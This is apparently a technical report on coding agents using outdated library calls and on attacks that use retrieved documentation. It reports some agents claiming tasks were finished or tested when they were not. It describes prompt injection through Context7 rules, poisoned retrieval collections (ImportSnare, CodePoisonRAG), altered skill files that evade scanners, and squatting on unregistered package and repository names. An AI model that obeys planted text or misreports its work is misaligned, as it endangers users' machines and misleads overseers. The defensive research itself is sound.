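The version number helped a little here, and the source code of the installed library helped most. In a separate test, a model had to call a function from w3lib, a library for handling web pages. Without the source, it wrote a parameter name as base_url instead of baseurl, the name used in the installed version, so the program crashed. With the source, it used the right name. The researchers' system supplied the source and also planned each answer before writing it, so the planning may account for some of the advantage in the table.

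Models can struggle even when the required release falls well within the period their training data covers. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries, using releases from 2014 to 2023. Every prompt named the version, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o1 solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. Most of the models had probably seen the right call in training but had to distinguish it from the calls used in other releases.

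In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to set the smoothing of a chart in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. It used the parameter bw, which that version had deprecated in favour of bw_method and bw_adjust. The test was written to reject the old parameter, so it caught the mistake, but an ordinary test of the chart might have missed it.

### When memory and documentation disagree

A model may still write outdated code when its prompt includes the correct documentation, if it learned the old usage in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of scipy.histogram. The prompt states that SciPy has removed this function from its main namespace and that the code should call numpy.histogram directly. But the model may have learned the old call from many working programs, and to answer correctly it has to follow two sentences in the prompt instead.

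Ashik and colleagues collected 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023. They tested 11 models with earlier knowledge cutoffs: GPT-4o mini and ten open models from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families. Given only a short description of the change, the models wrote code that ran in 42.55% of cases. Adding the full documentation raised the rate to 66.36%.

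Both percentages exclude answers that ignored the change, which made up about 25% of answers with the description alone and 7% with documentation. Across all answers in the detailed results, the code used the change and ran without an error in about 34% of cases with the description alone and 58% with documentation. Some of that code may still have been wrong, because the researchers checked only whether it ran.

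Modified functions caused the most trouble. Even when the models had documentation, only 58.19% of the code that adopted a modification ran, probably because the function looked familiar and the models reused its old parameters. New functions caused a different mistake. When the task called for NumPy's new unique_values function, GPT-4o mini called the older numpy.unique and named a variable "unique_values".

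Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of code that ran from 66.36% to about 73.9%, a gain of about 7.5 percentage points. The 11.33% improvement reported in the paper is relative to the starting share. Most of the gain came from the self-check, which helped mainly with modified and new functions.

These models are weak by current standards. After the self-check, 47.9% of the remaining crashes came from errors unrelated to the change, such as bad syntax. Current models would probably do much better, although the LibEvoBench results show that they still do worse on changed functions than on unchanged ones.

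### Agents that can search and run code

A coding agent can correct many of these mistakes after seeing an error. Misra and colleagues gave models one visible test for each problem and kept the full tests hidden. When GPT-4.1-mini could see the error from a failed visible test and try again, its success rate rose from 44.2% to 68.0% on the hidden tests and from 50.0% to 79.3% on the visible ones. The larger gain on the visible tests means that some corrections passed the visible test without solving the problem.

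An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems with web search alone, and 55.3% when it could also run code. Retrieving the relevant documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. The best model with retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 59.4%.

Access to tools didn't always help. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with internet access and a terminal, solved 48.8%, the same share as the model answering once with no tools. One possible reason, suggested by Sonnet 4.6's failure to search in the LibEvoBench test, is that an agent may not use a tool it judges unnecessary.

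Running a call also does little to help the agent if the call fails without an error. *Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a task in Box, an online file service, that required a feature called Hubs. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported that it had finished. It completed the task correctly when given the documentation. Across the services tested, documentation helped most when it covered functions the model didn't already know.

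None of these tests includes a model newer than GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, and the agent results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The 48–51% range is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current agent fails. It better supports the conclusion that running code and reading the right documentation each correct some mistakes that a version number does not.

### Honest mistakes in documentation

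Documentation can describe the wrong release or contain mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, introduced such faults into the documentation of four less common Python libraries. They then measured how often four models, including GPT-4o-mini, completed a piece of code correctly. The table gives the relative change in the pass rate, from the least affected model to the most affected.

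| Fault | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Example code missing | −58% to −75% |
| Wrong prefix on the function's name in the example | −5% to −37% |
| Function's name replaced by a synonym in the text | −7% to −14% |
| Parameters renamed in the text | −5% to −14% |
| Nonexistent parameter added to the text | −2% to −6% |
| Parameter list missing | 0% to +3% |

The models coped fairly well with errors in the text when the example was right. But the first row exaggerates the value of examples, because each example contained the exact call the task required, so removing the example also removed the answer.

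When the examples differed from the task, removing them improved the results for four of the five models tested. DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate rose from 69.2% to 79.7%. The models had been copying the examples even though the task needed something else. An example written for another release could mislead an agent in the same way, and it may stay on a documentation page long after the library's developers have corrected the text around it.

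Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, go out of date too, and agents load them in every session. One survey flagged possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect agents. In 732 runs, two models tried to fix bugs with one of three real, outdated instructions left as it was, corrected or removed.

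One instruction gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved. Agents ran the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, an increase of a third. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so someone who checked only the result would not have noticed a problem.

The outdated command could also make an untested fix look tested. The folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. But the agents had sent its output through another program to shorten it, and the shell reported that program's success instead. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents usually recovered within a few calls, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same error.

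The effect of an outdated instruction depended on whether the task needed it. Agents followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two-thirds of runs, but never used an outdated code location that their tasks didn't require. Correcting an instruction removed the wasted work. Deleting it helped less, because Sonnet 5.5 then had to work out how to run the tests and needed as many calls as before.

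These agents followed outdated text, while the models that Ashik and colleagues tested often ignored correct text. The models and tasks differed, but together the results show that an agent needs a rule for choosing between conflicting sources. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed an instruction file over the project's existing code in 90.1% of scored choices. Adding one sentence that told them to prioritize the existing code reversed this. That experiment concerned coding style, but a similar sentence could tell an agent to trust the installed package over any page that contradicts it.

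### A procedure for checking library calls

An agent should go through these steps whenever it uses a function that it hasn't already seen working in the project:

| Step | How to do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the installed version | Run "pip show" or "npm ls" in the project's own environment | How the functions work in that version |
| Fetch the documentation for that version | Select the version on the documentation site, then read the changelog | Mistakes in the documentation and changes nobody recorded |
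| Inspect the installed package | Read the function's parameters and source code | Effects that are hard to see in the code, and parts that exist only in compiled form |
| Run the code | Try each new call on realistic input, and confirm that the tests ran | Code the test doesn't reach, and wrong results that no test checks |
| Treat deprecation warnings as failures | In Python, use "-W error::DeprecationWarning" | Changes that come without a warning |

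The agent should read the library's version from the installed package rather than the manifest, which may allow a range of versions. It should also avoid the default page of a documentation site, which often describes the newest release.

Official documentation can omit existing features. PyTorch had offered torch.Size since its earliest releases, but its documentation didn't list it until version 2.4 in July 2024. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) examined 165 releases and found a section on deprecations in the changelogs of only 38. An agent that reads only that section will miss changes listed elsewhere, so it should search the whole changelog for words such as "deprecated", "moved", "instead", "replaced" and "renamed".

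A function's signature doesn't always show which values its parameters accept. In one of Ashik and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini chose the right SciPy function and parameter but gave the parameter a value that doesn't exist. A test that runs the call exposes this kind of mistake.

Python hides most deprecation warnings that arise inside imported code by default, so an agent may run an outdated call without seeing a warning. Some libraries, including pandas, also announce changes with a FutureWarning, which needs its own setting. Editing the project won't fix a warning caused by another package, so the agent can exempt that package.

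Once the agent finds a deprecated call, it should read about the replacement before changing the code. Lin and colleagues warn that swapping the old name for the new one doesn't ensure the parameters are right.

Changes in a library's behaviour are hardest to catch when they raise no error. Adding the Python number 3.0 to a single 32-bit NumPy float gave a 64-bit result in NumPy 1, but gives a less precise 32-bit result in NumPy 2. The code runs without error in both versions, but a long calculation may produce slightly different figures.

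Le-Anh and colleagues' results suggest that many wrong answers can pass a check that only confirms the code runs. When models had the source code of the installed libraries, errors from undefined names fell from 26 to 4. But 420 of the 676 remaining failures were failed assertions, in which a test rejected what the program had done, compared with 413 when the models had only the task. Many of these were probably programming mistakes unrelated to the library's version, but without a test that checked the result, an agent could have accepted the code as finished. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) likewise found that wrong parameters in AI-written code often appear as faults that users notice.

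An agent needs an independent result to check its code's output against. When upgrading a library, it can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the outputs. When writing new code, it needs an answer from outside the program. For a script that reads tables from a PDF, a person could count the rows in one document and add up a column by hand. If a new release silently dropped the last row of each page, the table would still look tidy, but its row count and total wouldn't match the person's.

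## Deciding which documentation an agent may trust

Retrieval lets an agent correct what it learned in training, but it also lets outsiders influence what the agent installs and writes. An attacker can publish a page for agents to find, or register a package name that a company's documentation already mentions. Researchers have made both methods work in tests. In at least one case, someone had already published malware under a package name that official documentation could lead an agent to install.

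### How planted text reaches an agent

Suppose the agent with the PDF task searches for a library that can extract tables. An attacker's text would reach it in four stages:

1. **Publication.** The attacker puts the text where others will collect it, such as a forum answer, a code repository or a package's description page.
2. **Indexing.** A search engine or documentation service copies the page. Retrieval systems usually cut it into passages and store each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
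3. **Retrieval.** The system compares the agent's request with the stored passages and returns the closest matches. Some systems then use a second model, called a re-ranker, to keep only the best few.
4. **Use.** The passages go into the prompt beside the request, and the model writes its answer from both.

Indexing and retrieval select text for relevance. A false passage about extracting tables can be as relevant as a true one, so neither stage removes it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) point out in *CodePoisonRAG* that changing the document collection is enough to change what an unmodified model writes.

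In the last stage, the text can contain a false recommendation for a harmful package or unsafe code. It can also contain a hidden command for the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as sending a password file to an outside server. Researchers call such commands prompt injection.

Hidden commands are somewhat easier to recognise than false recommendations. A library manual has no reason to mention the user's passwords, so a filter or a cautious model can notice a command that does, but a false recommendation looks just like the answer the agent was searching for. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, argue that safety training can't and shouldn't police every neutral factual question. They add that simply filtering instructions out of a model's input would make the model much less useful.

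An install command in a manual is ordinary information to a person, but an agent with a terminal can run it immediately.

### Recommendations planted in a document collection

ImportSnare is an attack that uses false recommendations to make a model name a package of the attacker's choice when users ask ordinary coding questions. Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection but can't change or delete existing ones. The attacker can't see inside the retrieval model or the language model, and doesn't know exactly what users will ask, but can study large numbers of similar questions.

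A planted document has to rank above genuine documents on the same subject. It then has to outweigh what the model learned from its training data, which the team assumed contained only legitimate package names.

The tests covered Python, Rust and JavaScript, with models that included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. For popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. It could still succeed when planted documents made up only 0.01% of the collection. These are separate results, so the 50% rate doesn't necessarily apply at that proportion.

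The 0.01% figure is less surprising given that a planted document competes only with others on its subject. A collection of 10,000 documents might contain a few dozen about drawing charts, and an attacker's document on that subject only has to outrank those.

Without retrieved documents, models tend to recommend the same few packages. Ye and colleagues had two models complete a line that imports a machine-learning package, 100 times each. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time, under its import name sklearn, and GPT-4o chose it 98 times, as either sklearn or scikit-learn. An attacker's unknown package would have almost no chance of appearing in such answers unless the model retrieved documents.

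The attacker can also plant the documents first and publish the package only after seeing that models repeat its name. A documentation service that checked every package name when it indexed a page would find no malware, because the package wouldn't exist yet.

The success rates measure how often the models recommended the package, not how often it was installed. In the scenario Ye and colleagues describe, a developer copies the suggested code, sees an error about a missing package and installs it. A coding agent can do all of this itself within seconds, but an agent whose installs must pass the checks described earlier would install the package less often than the rates suggest. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

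### Example code with false safety claims

Planted documentation can do damage without naming any package. Gadey and colleagues tested this with example code that performs a common task, such as downloading a file, but contains a weakness the attacker chose. The code's comments falsely describe it as secure.

The team chose weaknesses from ten classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of flaw types. Path traversal, for example, lets someone who is allowed to download one file alter the request to reach other files.

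The attacker in this study knows even less about the target than the one in ImportSnare and can't send it test questions. The attacker guesses which tasks programmers will ask for, publishes at most one example per task in a public repository or dataset, and waits for somebody to copy that source into a retrieval system.

Gadey and colleagues added 85 such examples, in Java and C, to a collection of 12,053 genuine entries. The planted examples made up 0.7% of the total. An attack succeeded only if the example reached the model's prompt and the model's code then contained the chosen weakness.

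All 85 examples appeared among the top three results for the matching requests. The attack succeeded between 80% and 93% of the time, depending on which of three models wrote the code. The team then added CodeGuarder, a defence that retrieves security advice about specific vulnerabilities and puts it in the prompt. This lowered the success rate to between 40% and 71%, with the highest rate for Code Llama. The advice helped, but the models still often copied the bad example beside it.

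These percentages apply when a user asks for a task the attacker anticipated and the collection already contains the planted example. They don't estimate how often agents write vulnerable code in general. Some of the weaknesses might have appeared without the attack, since the definition of success doesn't exclude them. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62.07% of the C programs that models generated without retrieved examples were vulnerable.

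Package checks and lockfiles can't catch this attack, because the unsafe code may use only the standard library. Comments about security don't help either, since the attacker wrote them. A reviewer or an analysis tool has to trace the data from where outside input enters the program, such as a file name in a web request, to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or querying a database. Steps along the way may change the input's form but leave it dangerous. If nothing along the path makes the input safe, the code is vulnerable.

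### Official files that name unregistered packages

Restricting an agent to a company's own website doesn't solve the problem, because the study of companies' llms.txt files found unregistered names in them. Jeremy Howard proposed the llms.txt format in September 2024. A typical file has a title, a short summary and links to the site's main pages, and software companies often include setup instructions.

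The fullest account of the research is a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*. The researcher Alon Hertz surveyed about 15,000 companies and collected llms.txt files from 6,214 live domains. The files' install and setup instructions contained more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that anyone could have claimed. The package names covered six registries, including PyPI and npm. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* credits the work to the firm Pandex.

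The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports 120 affected sites, or about 2% of the domains. That is compatible with 237 references, because one site can contain several. Some reports give the number of files as 8,565 and others as 8,265, and one of these is probably a typo.

The News International attributes the unregistered names in these files to abandoned packages, copying errors and renamed projects, none of which requires anyone to tamper with the files. Its term for the risk, slopsquatting, is misleading here because the names came from the companies' own documentation. A model that never invents package names would still be exposed, because it would copy these names correctly.

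Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that did nothing except report when somebody installed them. By his account, the first report came within four minutes from inside a Fortune 500 company, and one from another such company followed within an hour. Reports from dozens of other organisations came later, according to The News International. Hertz took no data, and he withheld the companies' names because they were still correcting their files.

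An install report doesn't show who or what ran the command. A person may have followed the instructions, and automated malware scanners also open new packages soon after publication. Hertz's controlled tests, which used five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents, are better evidence about agents. In some cases the agents received only a company's name, found its official documentation and installed an unregistered package named there. The News International lists Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the affected tools. The tests show that agents can make this mistake but don't measure how often.

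The research also found a real malicious package. The documentation that Clerk, a login service, provides for agents could lead them to a package that a third party had registered on npm under the same name as a command in one of Clerk's own tools. When an agent runs a command through npx, npm's command runner, and the tool isn't installed locally, npx can download a package of that name from the registry. The third party's package sent information about the user's machine to an outside server.

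After Hertz reported the problem, Clerk corrected its documentation to specify @clerk/eslint-plugin as the package that supplies the command. Nobody else can register that package, because only Clerk can publish in the @clerk scope. 三村's account doesn't establish whether the attacker took the name from Clerk's documentation.

Ahrefs, which sells web-traffic tools, found that 97% of the llms.txt files on sites it tracks received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests to the remaining files, and among those tools Claude-Code ranked second, behind OpenAI's crawler. The average file therefore poses little risk, but coding agents do read some of them, and files with a software company's setup instructions are likely to be among them.

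Prompt injections appear to be rare in llms.txt files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them and found that only a few contained injections and that website plugins had generated two-thirds of the files. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) notes that one plugin with 3 million installations creates the file by default, so a site may publish one that nobody there has read. The llms.txt specification provides no way to sign a file or prove that nobody has altered it.

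webhosting.today also describes a demonstration from October 2025 in which a website recognised AI crawlers and served them false content. A person who opens the same page in a browser may see nothing wrong. Anyone investigating an agent's mistake therefore needs the text the agent actually received, and the agent should keep a copy of it.

### Package descriptions aimed at agents

An attacker can also make the malicious package's own page attractive to agents. The security company ReversingLabs named one such campaign PromptMink and attributed it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that raises money for the regime by targeting people in cryptocurrency and financial technology. A news story reposted on longform.social reports bait packages with persuasive descriptions and working features. ReversingLabs calls the technique "LLM Optimization (LLMO) abuse and knowledge injection". It resembles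 search-engine optimisation, but is meant to get coding agents to find and choose the package.

ReversingLabs describes the campaign as "AI coding agents manipulated into installing and using malicious dependencies". This implies both that the attacker meant to manipulate agents and that agents installed and used the packages, and these claims need different evidence. The wording of a package page can support the claim about intent, especially if it addresses agents directly, but it is weaker evidence if it would also attract human developers or improve the page's search ranking.

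An agent's log can show that it installed a package but not that the description persuaded it to, because the agent might have chosen the package for its features or copied the name from elsewhere. A controlled test could settle the question by giving agents the same task with either the persuasive description or a plain one, and comparing how often they chose the package. Attribution to North Korea doesn't help, since it only concerns who wrote the pages.

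Such packages can pass two sensible checks. An agent that compares the description with the task will find a good match, because the attacker wrote the description for that purpose. If the agent tests the package on a sample file, the advertised feature works. The package's age, its publisher and approval from someone outside the conversation are more useful, since persuasive text doesn't change them.

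### Services that supply library documentation

Many developers connect their agents to a service that finds current documentation. Context7, made by Upstash, is one of the most popular. It works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that its server has about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads.

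Researchers at Noma Labs found that Context7 could deliver hidden commands, and called the flaw ContextCrush. Library maintainers could write custom rules for AI assistants, and Context7 passed these on without checking or filtering them. SC Media describes how an attacker could have used this:

1. The attacker registers a fake library on Context7.
2. The attacker writes harmful commands in the library's custom rules.
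3. A developer's agent requests that library's documentation and receives the commands with it.
4. The agent may follow them, because they come from a server the developer has chosen to trust.

The commands could have made an agent delete the developer's files or send private ones to the attacker. SC Media reports that Upstash has released a fix and that there is no evidence of real attacks. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, lists versions 2.1.2 and earlier as vulnerable, so teams should check that they run a later one.

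Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 prompt injection via custom AI instructions* gives it a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10. The score reflects no damage to Context7 itself but a high impact on connected systems, which here means the developer's computer. It also reflects that the attacker needs an account and that a user must first act, in this case by requesting the documentation. Agents make such requests routinely, so the medium rating offers little reassurance to a team that relies on Context7.

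Filtering the custom rules deals with hidden commands there, but it doesn't make the documentation accurate. Backslash Security found separate ways to influence an agent's code through outside content that Context7 supplies, and reported them to Upstash. Backslash's researchers also point out that a disclaimer in Context7's documentation describes its projects as "community-contributed". A team that approves the service is therefore accepting content from many authors, most of whom it knows nothing about.

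### Choosing which sources to accept

A team can limit these risks with four rules, each of which makes some useful information unavailable. The comparison below is an inference from how the attacks work, not the result of a head-to-head test.

| Rule | What it helps against | What still gets through | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read official sources only | Planted forum answers and tutorials | Unregistered names and mistakes in official files | Community answers, and libraries without their own site |
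| Read the documentation shipped with the pinned version | Pages planted elsewhere, and text about other releases | A malicious package that describes itself | Help with choosing a package |
| Require independent sources to agree | A single planted page | Several pages by one attacker, and copied mistakes | New and obscure packages |
| Never install on the word of a retrieved page | Planted package names, even on official sites | Unsafe example code, and commands that install nothing | Speed, when a package is new to the team |

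An official-sources rule works only if the agent can tell which site is official. Appearing in search results doesn't show that a site is official, because an attacker may have built it. The team can keep a list of approved documentation addresses for the libraries it uses most, and have a person add to it. The rule's main drawback is that it excludes much example code, which often appears in tutorials and forum answers. Chen and colleagues found that models did much worse on unfamiliar libraries without examples. If the team allows unofficial examples, somebody should review the resulting code for the weaknesses that Gadey and colleagues planted.

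Documentation shipped with the installed package matches the code the agent will run, and Le-Anh and colleagues got their best results from the installed source code. The lockfile's hash covers these files too, so nobody can change them after the team has approved the release. But an agent can read them only after someone has chosen and downloaded the package, and a malicious package's documentation will describe it as safe.

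Some tools make this documentation easier for an agent to find. The npm package *agdex*, described on Pkg Stats, adds a compressed index of version-matched documentation to a project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. The team has to rebuild such an index whenever the project changes versions, or the agent will load outdated guidance in every session. The tool is also another dependency that the team has to check.

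Agreement between sources is easy to misjudge because the sources may not be independent. Ye and colleagues expect the attacker to plant many documents, so five retrieved pages that name the same package may have one author. Honest authors also copy from each other. When Alibaba repeated the invented huggingface-cli command in its README, a large company seemed to have confirmed the command.

Sources are usefully independent only if the same person couldn't have written or arranged them all. Even a company's website and a registry page may not be independent. If the company's llms.txt file names an unregistered package, an attacker can register a malicious package under that name and put the company's web address on its registry page. Each page will then appear to confirm the other. However, the attacker can't give the package a long history or produce a provenance record from the company's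 own repository.

Forbidding the agent to install a package solely because a retrieved page mentions it covers the most attacks with the least disruption. The agent can still read any page and propose any package, but a package new to the project must pass the checks described earlier or be on the team's approved list before the installer runs. This would apply to a package named in ImportSnare's planted documents, a stale llms.txt file or a PromptMink package page. Teams mostly reuse packages they already have, so the rule should only occasionally cause delays.

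The same rule has to cover package sources, because the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests often accepted untrusted ones. In *AI coding agents cannot tell good setup instructions from malicious ones*, guillermopower suggests that models have memorised the names of popular packages, whereas unfamiliar sources are common in legitimate company setups. The agent's judgement is therefore least reliable about sources, which are also what a planted page can most easily exploit. The team should set the permitted registries in the installer's configuration and block any command that adds another.

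None of the four rules fully deals with a hidden command from a source the team has approved, as in ContextCrush. As a precaution, a separate model with no terminal or file access can read the retrieved pages and give the working agent only a package name, a version and the relevant function calls. A hidden command can still distort that answer, but it can't directly delete anything. The working agent should have only the file and network access its task requires.

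### When sources disagree

An agent also needs an order of priority for conflicting sources, which depends on the question. For a package name, the project's reviewed manifest comes first, followed by approved official documentation and then other pages. For a function call, the installed package comes first, because that is the code that will run. An agent should not add a package source or switch off a check on the authority of any document, even an official one.

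In the PDF example, the project's manifest might already list tabula-py while a retrieved tutorial recommends a different package as its secure replacement. The agent should keep using tabula-py and tell the user about the conflict. The tutorial may be right, since projects do change their names, but an attacker would also claim that a well-known library has a safer successor. The user can check the library's official site before the agent installs anything.

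## Vetting repositories and skill files an agent fetches

A user may ask an agent to clone a repository (download a project's folder from a service such as GitHub) or to install a skill that a stranger wrote. Either can contain commands that the agent then runs. Models also guess repository addresses and skill names, and get them wrong far more often than package names.

### Why a skill file needs more care than a web page

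An agent usually reads a web page for one task, but a skill stays installed. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file, and sometimes scripts, that the agent loads when it judges that a task matches the skill's description. One bad line in a skill can therefore affect many tasks over several months. The agent also treats that line as guidance its user chose and follows it with the user's permissions.

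In July 2026 Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. About half were exact copies, leaving 1,877,981 distinct files. Developers mostly share skills by copying folders, and no central registry records where a copy came from or which version it is.

If a maintainer removes a dangerous command from a skill, most existing copies will probably keep it. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the files' edit histories to trace how skills spread between repositories, and found that only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. In earlier research, the comparable figure for security fixes in copied code files was 47% to 84%.

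### How an invented package spread through skill files

On 17 October 2025, one commit added 47 machine-written skill files to the public repository wshobson/agents. At least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift, supposedly a tool for updating React code, but no such package existed on npm. Eriksen concludes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model had merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and that apparently nobody had reviewed the files.

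The files used npx, which asks for confirmation before downloading a package, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to agree.

By January 2026 the name had spread to 237 repositories. About 100 were forks that kept the file in its original place, and one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories. Someone translated the file into Japanese, and someone else replaced npx with bunx, a similar command from another tool, but kept the invented name. None of the repositories was prominent, so few people or agents may have used the file.

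Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name while searching npm and GitHub for npx commands that used nonexistent packages. Eriksen registered it with an empty package on 14 January, before any attacker did. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners, and 12 over the next five days. Downloads of other newly claimed names usually fall to zero after the first day, so Eriksen thinks the 12 came from agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but people could have run the command themselves, and no agent logs confirm the explanation.

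Correcting the package name doesn't make a skill safe. The security company Snyk audited one of the affected skills in March (skills.sh, *react-modernization*, 2026). The skill told agents to run the real jscodeshift, but with scripts fetched from the web. Snyk rated it a medium risk because whoever controls those scripts can change what the agent runs.

### Skills altered to recommend one package

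Nobody appears to have planted react-codeshift deliberately, but two studies from May 2026 tested what an attacker could achieve by altering a skill file.

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Dependency Steering, in which the attacker alters a useful skill so that a model adds a particular package to its code during ordinary Python tasks. The researchers used a program that repeatedly revised the added text, guided by the versions that had worked. They compared this method with a plain instruction to use the package and with a simpler automated search.

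The table gives the percentage of answers that used the chosen package. The first three columns of results cover tasks that a language model wrote about long-popular packages, and the last column covers popular Stack Overflow questions.

| Model | Plain instruction | Simpler search | Dependency Steering | Dependency Steering, Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.14 | 9.13 | 78.57 | 39.39 |
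| Phi-4-mini | 11.69 | 10.39 | 35.06 | 21.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.67 | 76.67 | 89.66 | 31.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.29 | 61.29 | 93.55 | 52.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 87.50 | 93.75 | 100.00 | 62.07 |

The two largest Qwen models invented no package names on the same model-written tasks when given an ordinary skill, but they were the easiest to steer.

These rates are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. For the main tests, the team switched off the part of the program that rewarded inconspicuous text. Judging by the percentages, some test sets seem to have held only a few dozen prompts. The models are small and old, and the study measured what they wrote, not what an agent installed.

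Removing the package name or obscuring it heavily cut the attack's success rate to zero, so a careful reviewer can look for the name. A simple text search might miss it, though, because the attack worked almost as well when the name was lightly disguised.

### Skills that make a model less careful

In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the Neutral Prompting Attack, which alters a skill with guidance that sounds harmless but makes a model more likely to name packages that don't exist. Reviewers can't detect the attack by searching the skill for a malicious package name, because the added guidance doesn't contain one. An attacker would still have to register the names the model produces.

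On the model-written tasks, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's answers containing an invented package rose from 3.53% with an ordinary skill to 57.76% with the altered one. For the other three open models tested, it rose from 5.21% to 12.32%, from 8.85% to 27.27% and from 37.22% to 51.42%. An older attack, tested for comparison, raised the rate only slightly. A skill developed on the Qwen model also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.28% to 29.29%, so the effect isn't confined to small open models.

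Hsu and colleagues also measured how often agents ran an install command for an invented package. A second version of the skill, called "stealth" in the table, was rewritten to look more natural.

| Agent | Ordinary skill (%) | Altered skill (%) | Stealth version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.33 | 90.77 | 38.06 |
| OpenCode | 1.05 | 60.34 | 27.99 |
| OpenHands | 1.11 | 82.29 | 42.52 |

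The study used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B by default and mentions no other model for this test, so the Claude Code row probably doesn't report results from a Claude model.

Ten computer science students read the skills without knowing which were altered. Half would have enabled the stronger version, and all ten would have enabled both the stealth version and the ordinary skill. They rated the stealth version 1.2 out of 7 for suspiciousness, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary one. The group was small, but the result suggests that a quick reading isn't enough to spot an altered skill.

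An allowlist reduced the attack's success to zero, but checks against the registry barely changed it. The second result is puzzling, because a check that blocks packages missing from the registry should stop an agent from installing any of these packages. The test may have counted packages the model proposed even when an installer would have refused them.

### What scanners caught

Most scanners missed the altered skills in both studies. Cisco's Skill Scanner and SkillRisk flagged none of them. SkillCheck from Repello AI rated all of them as low risk, although it had rated the unaltered skill in the Neutral Prompting study as high risk. Snyk's tools flagged every altered skill at first, but passed them after the researchers used the tools' feedback to revise the text.

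SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behavior, flagged all five Dependency Steering skills. After a similar revision, SandyClaw downgraded one of them from malicious to suspicious. That skill still made Qwen2.5-Coder 7B use the chosen package in 65.52% of answers.

Scanners also disagree about skills already in circulation. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Rivera, Appel and Paz) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

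### Fetching the wrong repository

People often remember a GitHub repository's name but not its owner. They may ask an agent to "clone librepods" when the address is kavishdevar/librepods, and the agent then has to supply the owner.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for a command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for the ten repositories created in 2025 and trending on GitHub at the time, compared with 0.9% for the five well-known repositories created between 2013 and 2018.

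The researchers attribute the gap to the models' training data, which probably didn't include most of the recent projects. Newer models may have been trained on these ten, but the same problem will arise with projects that appear after their knowledge cutoffs.

In 27% of answers about the recent repositories, the named owner had no GitHub account, so anyone could have registered that name. The researchers call registering such addresses HalluSquatting. They registered one wrong address for librepods, put a harmless copy of the project there, and tested whether coding assistants would fetch it. They added simulated attacks only on their own machine.

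| Assistant | Fetched the researchers' repository (of 20 trials) | Also carried out the simulated attack (of 20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 4–5 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4–7 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |
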